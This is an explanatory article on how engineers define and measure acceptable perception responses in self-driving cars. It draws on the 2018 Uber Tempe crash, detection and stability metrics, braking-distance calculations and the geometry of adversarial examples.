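# The boundary between acceptable and chaotic responses in self-driving perception, and why it is hard to map

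## Perception models, their inputs and the boundary to be mapped

A self-driving car relies on a perception model, which is learned software that turns readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of the objects, lanes, signs and free space around the car. The description is good enough to drive by for most readings but not all, and sometimes a slight change in the readings changes the description abruptly. Perception went wrong in a well-documented crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

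The car, a modified Volvo XC90 with an operator in the driver's seat, was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry road with street lighting. Its radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 100 metres away. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the software's record of what followed and set it out step by step in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

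| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating several times | standing still after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
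| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a companion to the final report, uses "unknown" at 1.5 seconds where the final report uses "other". Both terms refer to an object the software could not classify.

The forecast of the object's movement depended on its label. The software gave each class a typical goal, so it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It combined the goal with the object's tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software also dropped the tracking history.

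The rows at 4.2 and 3.9 seconds show the effect. At 4.2 seconds the label changed from other to vehicle, and the system discarded the object's history and forecast a stationary vehicle. By 3.9 seconds the label had held long enough for a little history to build up, and the system forecast a vehicle driving along the next lane. Neither forecast put anything in the car's way. Then the label changed again, and the history was lost again. The system treated a woman walking across the road as a series of new objects, each parked or driving ahead, and never kept the record of her sideways movement long enough to forecast her path correctly.

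The software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict from their measured speed that they would cross, but only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified the woman the car hit as one. It did not predict a collision with her until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the braking that the design allowed could no longer prevent the crash. It then held back braking for another second, a feature Uber had added because of false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

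Other factors besides the labels contributed to the pedestrian's death. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it traced several contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. Volvo's own emergency braking was also off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement.

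The cause of the changing labels is open to some dispute. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a "flickering" identification and attribute it partly to sensor fusion, the step that merges the findings of the different sensors, which gave priority first to one sensor and then to another. The NTSB's timeline only partly supports this. It shows a single switch, from radar to lidar at 5.2 seconds, and lists lidar as the source of every later label. Most of the flickering therefore seems to have occurred while lidar had priority.

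### From sensor readings to a planned path

The Uber car had eleven cameras, eight radars and a roof-mounted lidar. Its perception software turned their readings into tracked objects, each with a class, a position, a heading and a speed. Perception in newer designs works in much the same way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the robotaxi company combines camera, lidar and radar data over time into objects, semantics (what each part of the scene is) and embeddings (long lists of numbers that later parts of the system use but people cannot read directly). Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, treat the result as the car's model of its world, which a separate system uses to calculate how to drive. Conventional software can check a planned manoeuvre against that model before the car carries it out, but if the model omits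 a pedestrian, the check will pass a manoeuvre that hits her.

A perception model learns from examples how to tell a pedestrian from a lamp post, without an engineer writing the rule. Engineers collect images labeled with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, to reduce a "loss" that measures its errors. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists typical errors: missed objects, wrong classes, and wrong positions. A common loss for labels is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. If the image shows a pedestrian and the model assigns "pedestrian" a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.1 it is 2.30. The algorithm repeatedly shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss over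 the training images.

The point at which the answer switches from "pedestrian" to "background" is a by-product of all those small shifts, not something anyone chose. Large networks are so hard to interpret that nobody can work out this point from the parameters. Training also tests the model only on the training images. The National Academies point out that the loss rarely reaches zero even on those images, and that a loss of zero would not guarantee anything about the model's performance on new images after deployment. Statistical theory provides limits on the loss for new data, but they depend on assumptions that don't hold in practice.

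Some newer models also produce the driving plan. *Commit2Drive* (2026) defines an end-to-end model as one network that learns perception, prediction and planning, and maps sensor inputs to trajectories. The network is differentiable, so the training algorithm can trace an error in the final path back to every parameter, including those that process the raw image. The end-to-end model in *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) outputs a speed profile and a set of waypoints, which are the positions the car should pass through. At every step, the planner in *AutoE2E* (2026) uses camera images plus pictures of the map and the chosen route, which are two more inputs that could go wrong.

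VECTOR-Drive refines random noise into a path, so the same image could lead to somewhat different paths on different runs. AutoE2E does no random sampling and returns one path for each input. To map the boundary for a planner that starts from noise, an engineer has to either hold the noise fixed or measure how often the path for a given image is acceptable.

According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a model trained end to end now controls Waymo's commercial fleet, but Waymo has kept objects as an intermediate product. In the diagram in Tsui's (2026) *ML at Waymo*, the sensor encoder passes objects and embeddings to a decoder, which outputs driving actions. A vision-language model, which handles images and text together, adds hints about unusual scenes, but Waymo (2026) considers such models too slow for real-time control.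 An engineer with access to such a system can examine the objects and the path separately.

If the path is the only output, the engineer must define the boundary in terms of the path. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a car that must keep one metre clear of pedestrians. As dusk falls on an otherwise unchanged scene, the planned clearance might shrink from 1.4 metres to 1.2, then 1.05, then 0.95. The last path fails the requirement, although no label has switched and the path has changed only gradually. Conversely, the network may represent a parked van badly and still plan a good path around it.

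### How many inputs there are

The input space is the set of all sensor readings that a model could receive. For a single colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels its size is easy to work out. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image holds 1920 × 1080 × 3 = 6,220,800 values. Each value has 256 possible levels. The number of possible images is therefore

256^6,220,800 = 10^(6,220,800 × 2.40824) ≈ 10^14,981,000,

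or about 10 to the power of 15 million. Printed at 3,000 digits a page, the number would fill some 5,000 pages. A million cars that each recorded 30 images a second for a century would collect about 10^17 images, a number with 18 digits. And this is one frame from one camera. A second camera doubles the exponent, as does a second frame.

Almost none of these images are road scenes. Choosing every value at random produces what looks like television static, and nobody could wait long enough to see anything else. Nobody has a formula that separates road scenes from other images, so the boundary between acceptable and chaotic responses runs through a set of images whose own limits are unknown.

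There are too many images to test even if we consider only realistic ones. If each value in a single photograph of a street can stay the same or move up or down by one level, a change no driver would notice, there are about 3^6,220,800 possible images, or 10 to the power of 3 million. The National Academies also point out that in data with so many dimensions, every input is far from every other when compared by raw pixels, which makes it hard even to define which inputs the training data cover. For example, turning the camera slightly changes a great many pixel values even though the street stays the same. Since nobody can test every input, researchers have to choose which ones to test and justify what they infer about the rest.

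### When a change of answer is a fault

A photograph of an empty road can be blended in 1,000 equal steps into a photograph of the same road with a pedestrian on it. A classifier, a model that picks one label from a list, must change its answer somewhere along the way if it labels both photographs correctly. The change might come between steps 412 and 413, where two images that look identical get different labels. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer switches. Every classifier that can give more than one answer has such a boundary, so a switch is not in itself a fault. If the pedestrian is 300 metres away and a few pixels tall, the label can flip from frame to frame without causing harm, but at 30 metres, each frame in which the classifier misses her leaves the car less of the distance it needs to stop.

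A chaotic response is an abrupt change in the output that is out of proportion to a small change in the input. (The word is loose here and does not refer to chaos theory.) Labels have no halfway point, so every switch is abrupt, and a switch counts as chaotic only if the change in the scene does not justify it. At step 413 of the blend the pedestrian is half transparent, and either answer is defensible. The National Academies describe an unjustified switch, in which a faint pattern added to a photograph of a school bus made the image classifier AlexNet label it an ostrich, though people see no difference between the two pictures. The flicker in Tempe also fits this definition, because the label alternated several times in 1.1 seconds, while the car covered about 22 metres and the woman and her bicycle stayed the same.

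A response is acceptable if it meets a stated requirement, such as detecting a pedestrian early enough to stop. The acceptability boundary, or "the boundary" for short, is the set of inputs at which responses stop being acceptable. It depends on the rest of the car as well as on the perception model, so it can move even when no decision boundary does. After the crash, for example, Uber changed its software so that an object kept its tracking history when its label changed. A change from vehicle to bicycle would then no longer erase the woman's earlier positions, so a sequence of labels that had been dangerous could become harmless.

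It is unclear how much this one repair achieved. Uber told the NTSB that in its own simulation, software from September 2018 run on the sensor data from the crash classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. But that software also contained other changes, and the correct label suggests that classification had improved too.

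A stable error, an output that is wrong but does not jump, can be just as dangerous as a flickering output. In Philadelphia on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at 72 mph, and two people died. The Ford was using hands-free driver assistance, which, unlike a self-driving system, requires the driver to watch the road. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reproduces the output of the system that combined camera and radar data. All six readings between 1.6 and 0.6 seconds before impact were "No vehicle", yet the camera image from one second before impact shows the stopped car about 100 feet ahead. A test that checked only for jumps would have missed the error in that second.

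Whether the error was also unacceptable depends on what the system is required to do. Ford did not expect radar-camera systems of that generation to detect a stationary vehicle as a hazard at night and at highway speed, and the NTSB agreed that the situation was probably beyond the car's collision-avoidance systems. The same output would clearly be unacceptable in a car with no attentive driver.

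For this reason Bloomfield and Rushby object to the attention that research gives to robustness, the property that small changes in the sensor data do not greatly change the output. They want assurance that perception is accurate. Their objection is valid but incomplete. A model that output "empty road" for every image would be perfectly robust, but flicker did damage in Tempe, so an engineer has to look for both inaccuracy and instability.

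### Terms for driving conditions

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. Defining an ODD does not establish that the system can handle those conditions. For the Tempe tests, Uber allowed speeds up to 45 mph on city and rural roads it had already mapped, by day or night, but excluded highways, heavy rain and snow. The crash happened within all of these limits. People do cross city streets outside crosswalks, but the NTSB found that the system's design did not account for them.

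The operational profile is how often each kind of input occurs in service. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If someone crossed mid-block in front of the car on one run in 2,000 by day and one run in 50 late in the evening, 50,000 daytime runs would contain about 25 such crossings and 50,000 late-evening runs about 1,000. The exposure would differ by a factor of forty, even though the ODD and the model are the same. Some situations are so rare that even 50,000 runs may contain none.

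An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data the model trained on, such as a camera image of a road under fresh snow for a model trained on dry Arizona streets. The National Academies warn that a learned model cannot be trusted on such inputs, and that they are difficult to detect with existing methods.

An edge case is a situation that is rare or absent in the training data, whether or not people find it unusual. A person walking a bicycle across a road at night would seem ordinary to most drivers, but it is an edge case for a model trained on few examples of it, and it can occur well inside the ODD.

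To map the boundary, engineers first decide which responses are acceptable and estimate how close the boundary lies to ordinary images. They then measure responses across driving conditions, search simulations for failures, and try to prove that certain sets of inputs cause none. They must also estimate how often real driving crosses the boundary, detect crossings while the car is moving, and combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

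## Deciding which responses are acceptable

Before engineers can look for the boundary, they have to define which responses are acceptable. This is often easy with ordinary software. A cruise control specification can require the car to hold its speed to within 2 km/h, which anyone can check. A similar specification for a pedestrian detector would have to state which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, and nobody can write one. ISO 21448, the international standard on hazards that arise even when no part of the car is broken, gives this as a reason for using machine learning. Its example, quoted in Gauerhof's *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving* (2024), is that no rule-based algorithm could recognise pedestrians in all their varieties.

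Even a written definition of a pedestrian leaves some cases unsettled. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a rider nor inside a vehicle. That covers someone pushing a bicycle, but labellers must still decide whether to count a child on a scooter or a man with one foot in a taxi. If they decide differently, the model is trained on contradictory labels. The unclear definition also leaves developers unsure which scenes they need to collect. Czarnecki and Salay suggest measuring this uncertainty by how often labellers disagree.

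Since nobody can define acceptable responses pixel by pixel, engineers rely on labelled examples, human performance or the consequences for the vehicle. Human performance is a vague standard because it could mean skilled driving or error-prone driving. Gauerhof cites research in which drivers anticipated a lane change more than two seconds ahead without a turn signal, and German statistics for 2021 in which driver error made up 88% of the causes of injury accidents. The standard is more useful for deciding what to leave out of a test, such as a sign so small or dark in the image that no person could read it.

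Gauerhof's thesis includes a template of requirements for pedestrian detection from 2018. It allows fewer than W1 false alarms and fewer than W2 misses per 1,000 frames, and position errors below C1 pixels vertically and C2 pixels horizontally. These limits have no set values because they depend on the car's speed and braking distance. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system, requires the system to recognise a pedestrian whenever the radar puts the time to collision below four seconds, which at 15 m/s means within 60 metres. To prevent unnecessary braking, the system must also reject false detections that do not resemble its training data.

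### Correctness

The usual test of a detector compares the boxes and classes it outputs with labels, which are the boxes a person has drawn around each object and the classes they have named. Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap of two boxes as the area they share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the labelled box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the predicted box is the same size but 10 pixels to the right. They share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. If the predicted box is 15 pixels to the right instead, the IoU is 2,500 / 5,500, or about 0.45.

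A common rule counts a prediction as correct if the class is right and the IoU is at least 0.5. A labelled object with no correct prediction is a miss, and a prediction that matches no labelled object is a false alarm. Under this rule the 15-pixel shift counts as one miss and one false alarm, although the car might drive just as well with the shifted box.

Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector finds. Both change with the confidence a prediction needs before it counts. Average precision combines them by going through the predictions from the most confident to the least. Suppose some images contain four pedestrians and the detector outputs five boxes:

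| Confidence | Result | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | correct | 1/1 |
| 0.90 | correct | 2/2 |
| 0.70 | false alarm | 2/3 |
| 0.60 | correct | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | false alarm | 3/5 |

The average uses the precision at each correct box and counts the pedestrian the detector missed as zero, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4 = 0.69. Benchmarks differ in the details of the calculation, and most report the mean over several classes.

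The score depends heavily on which images people chose to label. Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tested this with traffic signs on Indian roads at night. The makers of an existing benchmark had picked still images from video recordings and discarded frames with severe glare or blur. Mishra and colleagues ran three published systems on every frame of the recordings. Mean average precision fell from 94.5% to 65.7% for LENS-Net, from 90.8% to 70.5% for YOLO-TS and from 90.0% to 60.5% for YOLO-LLTS. LENS-Net scored highest on the still images but lower than YOLO-TS on the video.

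Correctness scores also don't reflect the order of the errors. Most self-driving systems pass detections to a tracker, which joins them into one object over time and can keep tracking it through short gaps in detection. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) describes a tracker that drops an object after nine consecutive misses. Two detectors could each miss a stopped car in 10 frames out of 100, which gives both a recall of 90%. If one misses every tenth frame, this tracker never loses the car, but if the other misses ten frames in a row, the tracker drops it.

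For these reasons, Gauerhof does not accept a high benchmark rank as an argument that a method is safe. The top-ranked method may still not be good enough, and a method with a lower average score may be safe if it meets the requirements.

### Steadiness

A steadiness score compares a model's outputs for the same object at different times. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, propose one for detectors that output three-dimensional boxes, the Stability Index. It takes two frames half a second apart and compares the detector's errors in them, so that an object's real movement does not count as a jump. For each object,

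SI = C × (L + E + H) / 3.

L is the overlap between the two predicted boxes when they differ only in location, after correcting for the object's true movement. E is the same measure for size, and H for heading. H is zero if the headings differ by 45 degrees or more. C is one minus the ratio of the change in confidence to the range that covers nearly all of the detector's confidence values. If the detector finds the object in only one of the two frames, the index is zero.

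Suppose a detector places a 4-metre-long car 0.2 metres too far forward in one frame and 0.2 metres too far back half a second later. The boxes are offset by 0.4 metres, so L = 3.6 / 4.4 = 0.82, while E and H are 1. If confidence drops from 0.9 to 0.7 and the detector's usual range is 0.8 wide, C = 1 − 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.75. The index is then 0.75 × 0.94 = 0.70, although a test of correctness would accept both boxes because each overlaps the true one by about 0.90. A detector that placed the car 2 metres too far forward with equal confidence in both frames would score 1.

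Wang and colleagues tested eleven detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of labelled sensor recordings, and the more precise detectors were mostly steadier too. In their published scores, the correlation between stability and average precision is about 0.83 for vehicles and 0.90 for pedestrians, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. These scores don't support the paper's conclusion that the two measures had "no evident correlation".

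There are exceptions, which matter when choosing between two particular models. TransFusion, the only one of the eleven that also used camera images, had the highest average precision for vehicles (79.0) but a Stability Index of only 82.3. DSVT had almost the same precision (78.8) and a Stability Index of 84.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that TransFusion scored lower because camera images make an object's position in space less certain. But in their breakdown of the index, the two detectors were almost equally steady in location (86.8 and 86.9) and TransFusion was steadier in size and heading, so its whole deficit came from fluctuating confidence.

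For labels, a simpler measure is the flip rate, the share of consecutive observations of the same object in which the label changes. Mishra and colleagues measured it on their own system, which detects signs in every third frame, tracks them and sorts them into 41 classes. To suppress flicker, the system keeps the last five labels for each sign. It locks a label that appears at least three times with an average confidence above 60%, and replaces it only if another label appears three times with clearly higher confidence. The flip rate was 0.69% with locking and 2.23% without it, and accuracy was 75.3% with locking and 65.2% without it.

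Steadiness and accuracy improved together in that comparison, but not in another variant, which locked a label on confidence alone, without requiring three appearances. Its flip rate was 1.24%, lower than that of the version without locking, but its accuracy was also lower, at 62.6%, because it held on to early mistakes. Mishra and colleagues also found that the classifier mistook a decorative blue roadside board for a direction sign with 89% confidence. That was enough for the system to lock the label, so an otherwise brief error could persist.

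### Consequence

An engineer can also start from an outcome the car must avoid, such as a collision, and work out what perception must deliver to prevent it. Suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs v² / 2a = 225 / 12 = 18.75 metres to stop. If a pedestrian standing in its lane becomes visible 25 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 6.25 metres, or about 0.42 seconds. At 10 frames a second, the detector can miss her in four frames and the car will still stop in time. If it misses her in a fifth, the car will have travelled 7.5 metres before braking, leaving 17.5 metres, and will hit her at √(225 − 2 × 6 × 17.5) ≈ 3.9 m/s.

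This assumes that the car brakes at full force as soon as the detector finds her. If the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the detector can miss only two frames. The result also changes with speed. The table shows this for the same pedestrian and brakes, without the delay.

| Speed | Braking distance | Distance to spare | Frames the detector can miss | Impact speed after one more miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
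| 10 m/s | 8.3 m | 16.7 m | 16 | 2.0 m/s |
| 12 m/s | 12.0 m | 13.0 m | 10 | 1.5 m/s |
| 15 m/s | 18.75 m | 6.25 m | 4 | 3.9 m/s |
| 17 m/s | 24.1 m | 0.9 m | 0 | 3.1 m/s |
| 18 m/s | 27.0 m | none | cannot stop | 4.9 m/s with no misses |

Five missed frames are harmless at 12 m/s and cause a collision at 15 m/s. The boundary therefore depends on the state of the vehicle as well as on the image, and a map of it has to include speed and road surface. On a wet road that limits braking to 4 m/s², the car at 15 m/s needs 28 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian even if the detector never missed her. In that case, and in the last row of the table, the car has to drive more slowly because a better detector would not help. A fixed rule such as SMIRK's four seconds also doesn't account for the road surface. At 15 m/s it gives the car 60 metres, which is ample on a dry road, but on ice that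 allows only 1 m/s² of braking the car would need 112.5 metres.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a taxiing aircraft that must stop after its camera system detects a certain sign. The aircraft moves at up to 15.43 m/s, brakes at 6 m/s² and must detect the sign from 85 metres. It travels 46 metres during the pilot's 3-second reaction time and another 20 while braking, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for the system to confirm the sign. At ten images a second, the system gets 12 images in that time, which matches the paper's figure. It confirms the sign after detecting it in a set number of those 12 images, in any order.

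Salay and colleagues work through a harder case, in which the car has already begun to brake for a stopped car and then loses sight of it. The car has a top speed of 11.11 m/s (40 km/h), brakes at 2.01 m/s² in normal use and at 2.86 m/s² in an emergency, and receives 10 detections a second. The worst moment for an interruption is 19.65 metres from the stopped car, when the moving car has slowed to about 7.9 m/s. It then accelerates because the road appears clear. After 0.48 seconds it is travelling at about 9.4 m/s and has about 15.5 metres left, just the distance it needs for an emergency stop. An interruption of five frames (0.5 seconds) is therefore too long. Since the tracker covers the first nine misses, the detector has to miss the stopped car at least 14 times to cause a crash.

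A crash requires fourteen misses, but fourteen may not be enough. For example, two separate runs of nine misses would be harmless because the tracker would bridge both. Salay and colleagues use the result to define a "risk-aware" metric, which counts only misses of the car directly ahead. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) reuses the case, with the same nine and five misses, for a detector that outputs two-dimensional boxes. The numbers hold only for a car with the same brakes, speed limit and tracker, so an engineer who changes any of these must recalculate them.

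Judging responses by their consequences also has gaps. It covers only the hazards that someone has thought of, and Salay and colleagues analyse only one in detail. They also assume that if the detector finds the car, everything else it reports about the car is right. A drive without a collision doesn't prove that perception was good, either. A model that misses a pedestrian has made the same error whether the pedestrian then steps back onto the kerb or walks on. The requirement should therefore also cover what could have happened.

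False alarms need a limit too, because a detector that reported a pedestrian in every frame would pass the braking test above but be useless on the road. Gauerhof notes that braking suddenly for a nonexistent object can cause a rear-end collision.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Because working out the physics of every scenario takes a lot of effort, some researchers instead judge each perception error by how much it affects the car's planner. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposes a metric that does this. It gives a small penalty for missing a truck far behind the car, which barely changes the plan, and a large one for missing a truck ahead, which changes it a great deal. When people without special training judged detections, they agreed with this metric significantly more often than with existing ones. This suggests that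 the metric captures some of what makes an error severe, although people's judgements don't show how many crashes a detector would cause.

*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) weights each error by how sensitive the car's plan is to the road user involved. In one test, it applied a stricter standard of detection to the road users who mattered most to the plan. The detector's score fell, so some of its errors involved these road users and were likely to affect driving.

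A perception error can also bring a plan close to changing without changing it. Suppose a planner gives each option a penalty and picks the option with the lowest. Staying in the lane has a penalty of 2 and slowing down has a penalty of 5. The detector then places a parked car half a metre too close to the lane, which raises the penalty for staying to 4.5. The planner still stays in the lane, so a metric based only on behaviour records no error, even though the gap between the options has shrunk from 3 to 0.5. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) addresses this by measuring the change in the planner's utility function, the formula it uses to rank its options.

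The objection to all such metrics is that their weights depend on the chosen planner. Suppose a detector misses a cyclist riding 2 metres to the side of the car's path. If the planner slows down for anyone within 3 metres, it would have slowed down had the cyclist been detected, so the miss counts as serious. A planner that reacts only within 1 metre would have done the same thing either way, so the miss doesn't affect the score. The detector therefore scores better with the less cautious planner. Updating the planner can also change every score, even if the perception model stays the same.

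This objection is right about absolute scores, but the metrics are still useful because the boundary does depend on the rest of the car. A planner's weights should not set the safety requirement, though, because they hide the planner's own mistakes. Braking distance is a better basis, since it depends on physics rather than on the planner. A perception contract states how large perception errors may be before the controller can no longer keep the car safe, which makes such a requirement precise enough to prove. Planner-based weights are more useful for deciding which of a detector's errors to fix first.

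### When the criteria disagree

Engineers can often spot a badly chosen criterion when one score improves while another gets worse. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the detector CenterPoint had higher average precision for vehicles than the detector Second (73.7 against 72.6) but a lower Stability Index (80.5 against 81.4). CenterPoint also did better on a common tracking score that counts misses, false alarms and swapped identities (54.8 against 53.8), so a team switching to it could not have detected the loss of stability from that score. A good tracker smooths out much of the detector's flicker, which makes the tracking score a poor measure of it.

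Choosing a detector for its stability alone can also mean choosing a less accurate one. Wang and colleagues trained CenterPoint to make similar errors on the same object in different frames, and varied how far apart those frames could be. As the maximum gap grew from 0 to 16 frames, the Stability Index for pedestrians rose from 71.9 to 73.1, but average precision for pedestrians fell from 70.2 to 67.8, below the original model's 69.5.

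Neither average shows which version is safer, because both mix errors that matter with errors that do not. Wang and colleagues also report that one detector's stability score was 95.5 for objects within 30 metres and 83.2 for those beyond 50. Much of the flicker in its overall score therefore came from objects so far away that a car at 15 m/s would have had plenty of time to recover. A change that steadied detection of only those distant objects would raise the average without improving detection of the pedestrian at 25 metres.

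Engineers can settle such a conflict by returning to the braking calculation and counting the errors that would use up the car's margin. For the car at 15 m/s, that means counting the approaches in which the detector misses a pedestrian in all of the first five frames after she comes within 25 metres. They can make the same count for each speed and road surface in the ODD, with a separate limit on false alarms. A new version that scores higher on average precision but fails on more approaches is a worse detector for this car.

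## Estimating how close the boundary lies to an ordinary image

Even when a detector finds a pedestrian in a photograph, a very small change to the photograph is often enough to make the detector miss her. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. One example is the school bus that AlexNet labelled an ostrich. Security researchers study these inputs because an attacker could use them, but each one also proves that an error lies within a certain distance of an ordinary image.

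To measure how far an image is from the boundary, researchers treat it as a point with one coordinate for each of its values, scaled from 0 to 1. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so changing every value by one level, or 1/255, moves the image by √3,072 / 255 ≈ 0.22.

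These are distances to the decision boundary. The acceptability boundary can be farther away, because a car can often miss a pedestrian in a few frames and still respond acceptably.

### Distance from random noise

Finding the nearest error exactly is impractical for a large network. Adding random noise to many copies of an image and counting the errors is much easier. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses a formula that turns this count into a distance.

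The formula is exact for a linear model, which multiplies each value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and classifies the image as "pedestrian" if the total exceeds a threshold. Its decision boundary is flat, so moving an image parallel to the boundary leaves the total unchanged, and only movement straight towards the boundary matters.

Suppose the boundary is a distance d away, and each value receives noise from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The part of the noise that points straight at the boundary then also has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. The model makes an error when that part is larger than d. The error rate μ is therefore

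μ = Φ(−d / σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so d is about 0.23. The noisy copies are much farther from the original, typically at a distance of σ√n, because each of the n values adds σ² on average to the squared length of the noise.

| Colour image | Number of values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the nearest error | Ratio |
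|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 5.5 | 0.23 | 24 |
| 1920 × 1080 | 6,220,800 | 249 | 0.23 | 1,070 |

In the full-HD case, the model is correct on 99% of noisy images at a distance of roughly 249, but there is an error 1,070 times closer. Random sampling rarely finds it because the noise spreads over millions of directions and very little of it points toward the boundary. Reducing the noise makes the search even harder. If the noise on the small image had a typical length of 0.23, a noisy copy would have about a 10^−669 chance of crossing the boundary.

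The formula also implies that the distance to the boundary grows slowly as errors become rarer. With the same noise, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a billion increases the distance only from 0.23 to 0.60.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested random sampling on German traffic signs in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They trained small networks to tell pairs of sign types apart, and a search found a small change that flipped the answer for 77% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these vulnerable images. Random changes up to twice as large as the one the search had found flipped 0.36% of the images, those up to five times as large flipped 5.1%, and those up to ten times as large flipped 36%. For ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 values instead of 2,700, random changes up to ten times as large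 flipped only 2.5% of the vulnerable images.

These results confirm that random tests miss most nearby errors, but they don't fit a flat boundary. With a flat boundary, random changes up to ten times as large would have changed the classification of only about one in 5,000 of the traffic signs. Either the real boundaries bend towards the images in many directions, or the search did not find the nearest errors.

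### Checking the formula on real networks

Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks that classify photographs from two public collections, CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels, ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes). For each test image, they estimated the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction for a linear model.

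Predictions for individual images could be inaccurate. For one CIFAR-10 image, the predicted distance to the wrong answer "frog" was 0.081, but the search found a "frog" error at 0.159. (The published figure for the share of noisy copies classified as "frog" is 0.21%, which would give a predicted distance of 0.115. A prediction of 0.081 requires 2.1%, so the percentage is probably a misprint.) For an ImageNet photograph of a panda, the predicted distance to "miniature poodle" was 0.246 and the measured distance was 0.189. But a search that accepted any wrong answer found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, so an estimate based only on poodle errors would have overstated the panda's safety margin about tenfold.

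The linear assumption fails most clearly after adversarial training, in which a network trains on images altered to be as misleading as possible. The CIFAR-10 network trained this way had errors farther from ordinary images than its performance in noise predicted. A similarly trained network for handwritten digits resisted small worst-case changes but was only 78.2% accurate in noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network.

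For boundaries of any shape, Ford and colleagues use a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If a model misclassifies a share μ of noisy copies, and μ is below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary reaches this limit, and no training method can exceed it without reducing the error rate in noise. However, the theorem applies to the noisy copies, not the original photograph, and errors may be much closer than the limit. To rule out closer errors, an engineer needs a certified distance, a radius within which the answer provably stays the same.

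### Why errors lie so close

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this question on an artificial problem now called Adversarial Spheres. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network must decide which sphere the point is on. After training on 50 million points, their network made no errors on 20 million new ones. By searching, they still found errors on the spheres, on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner one. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

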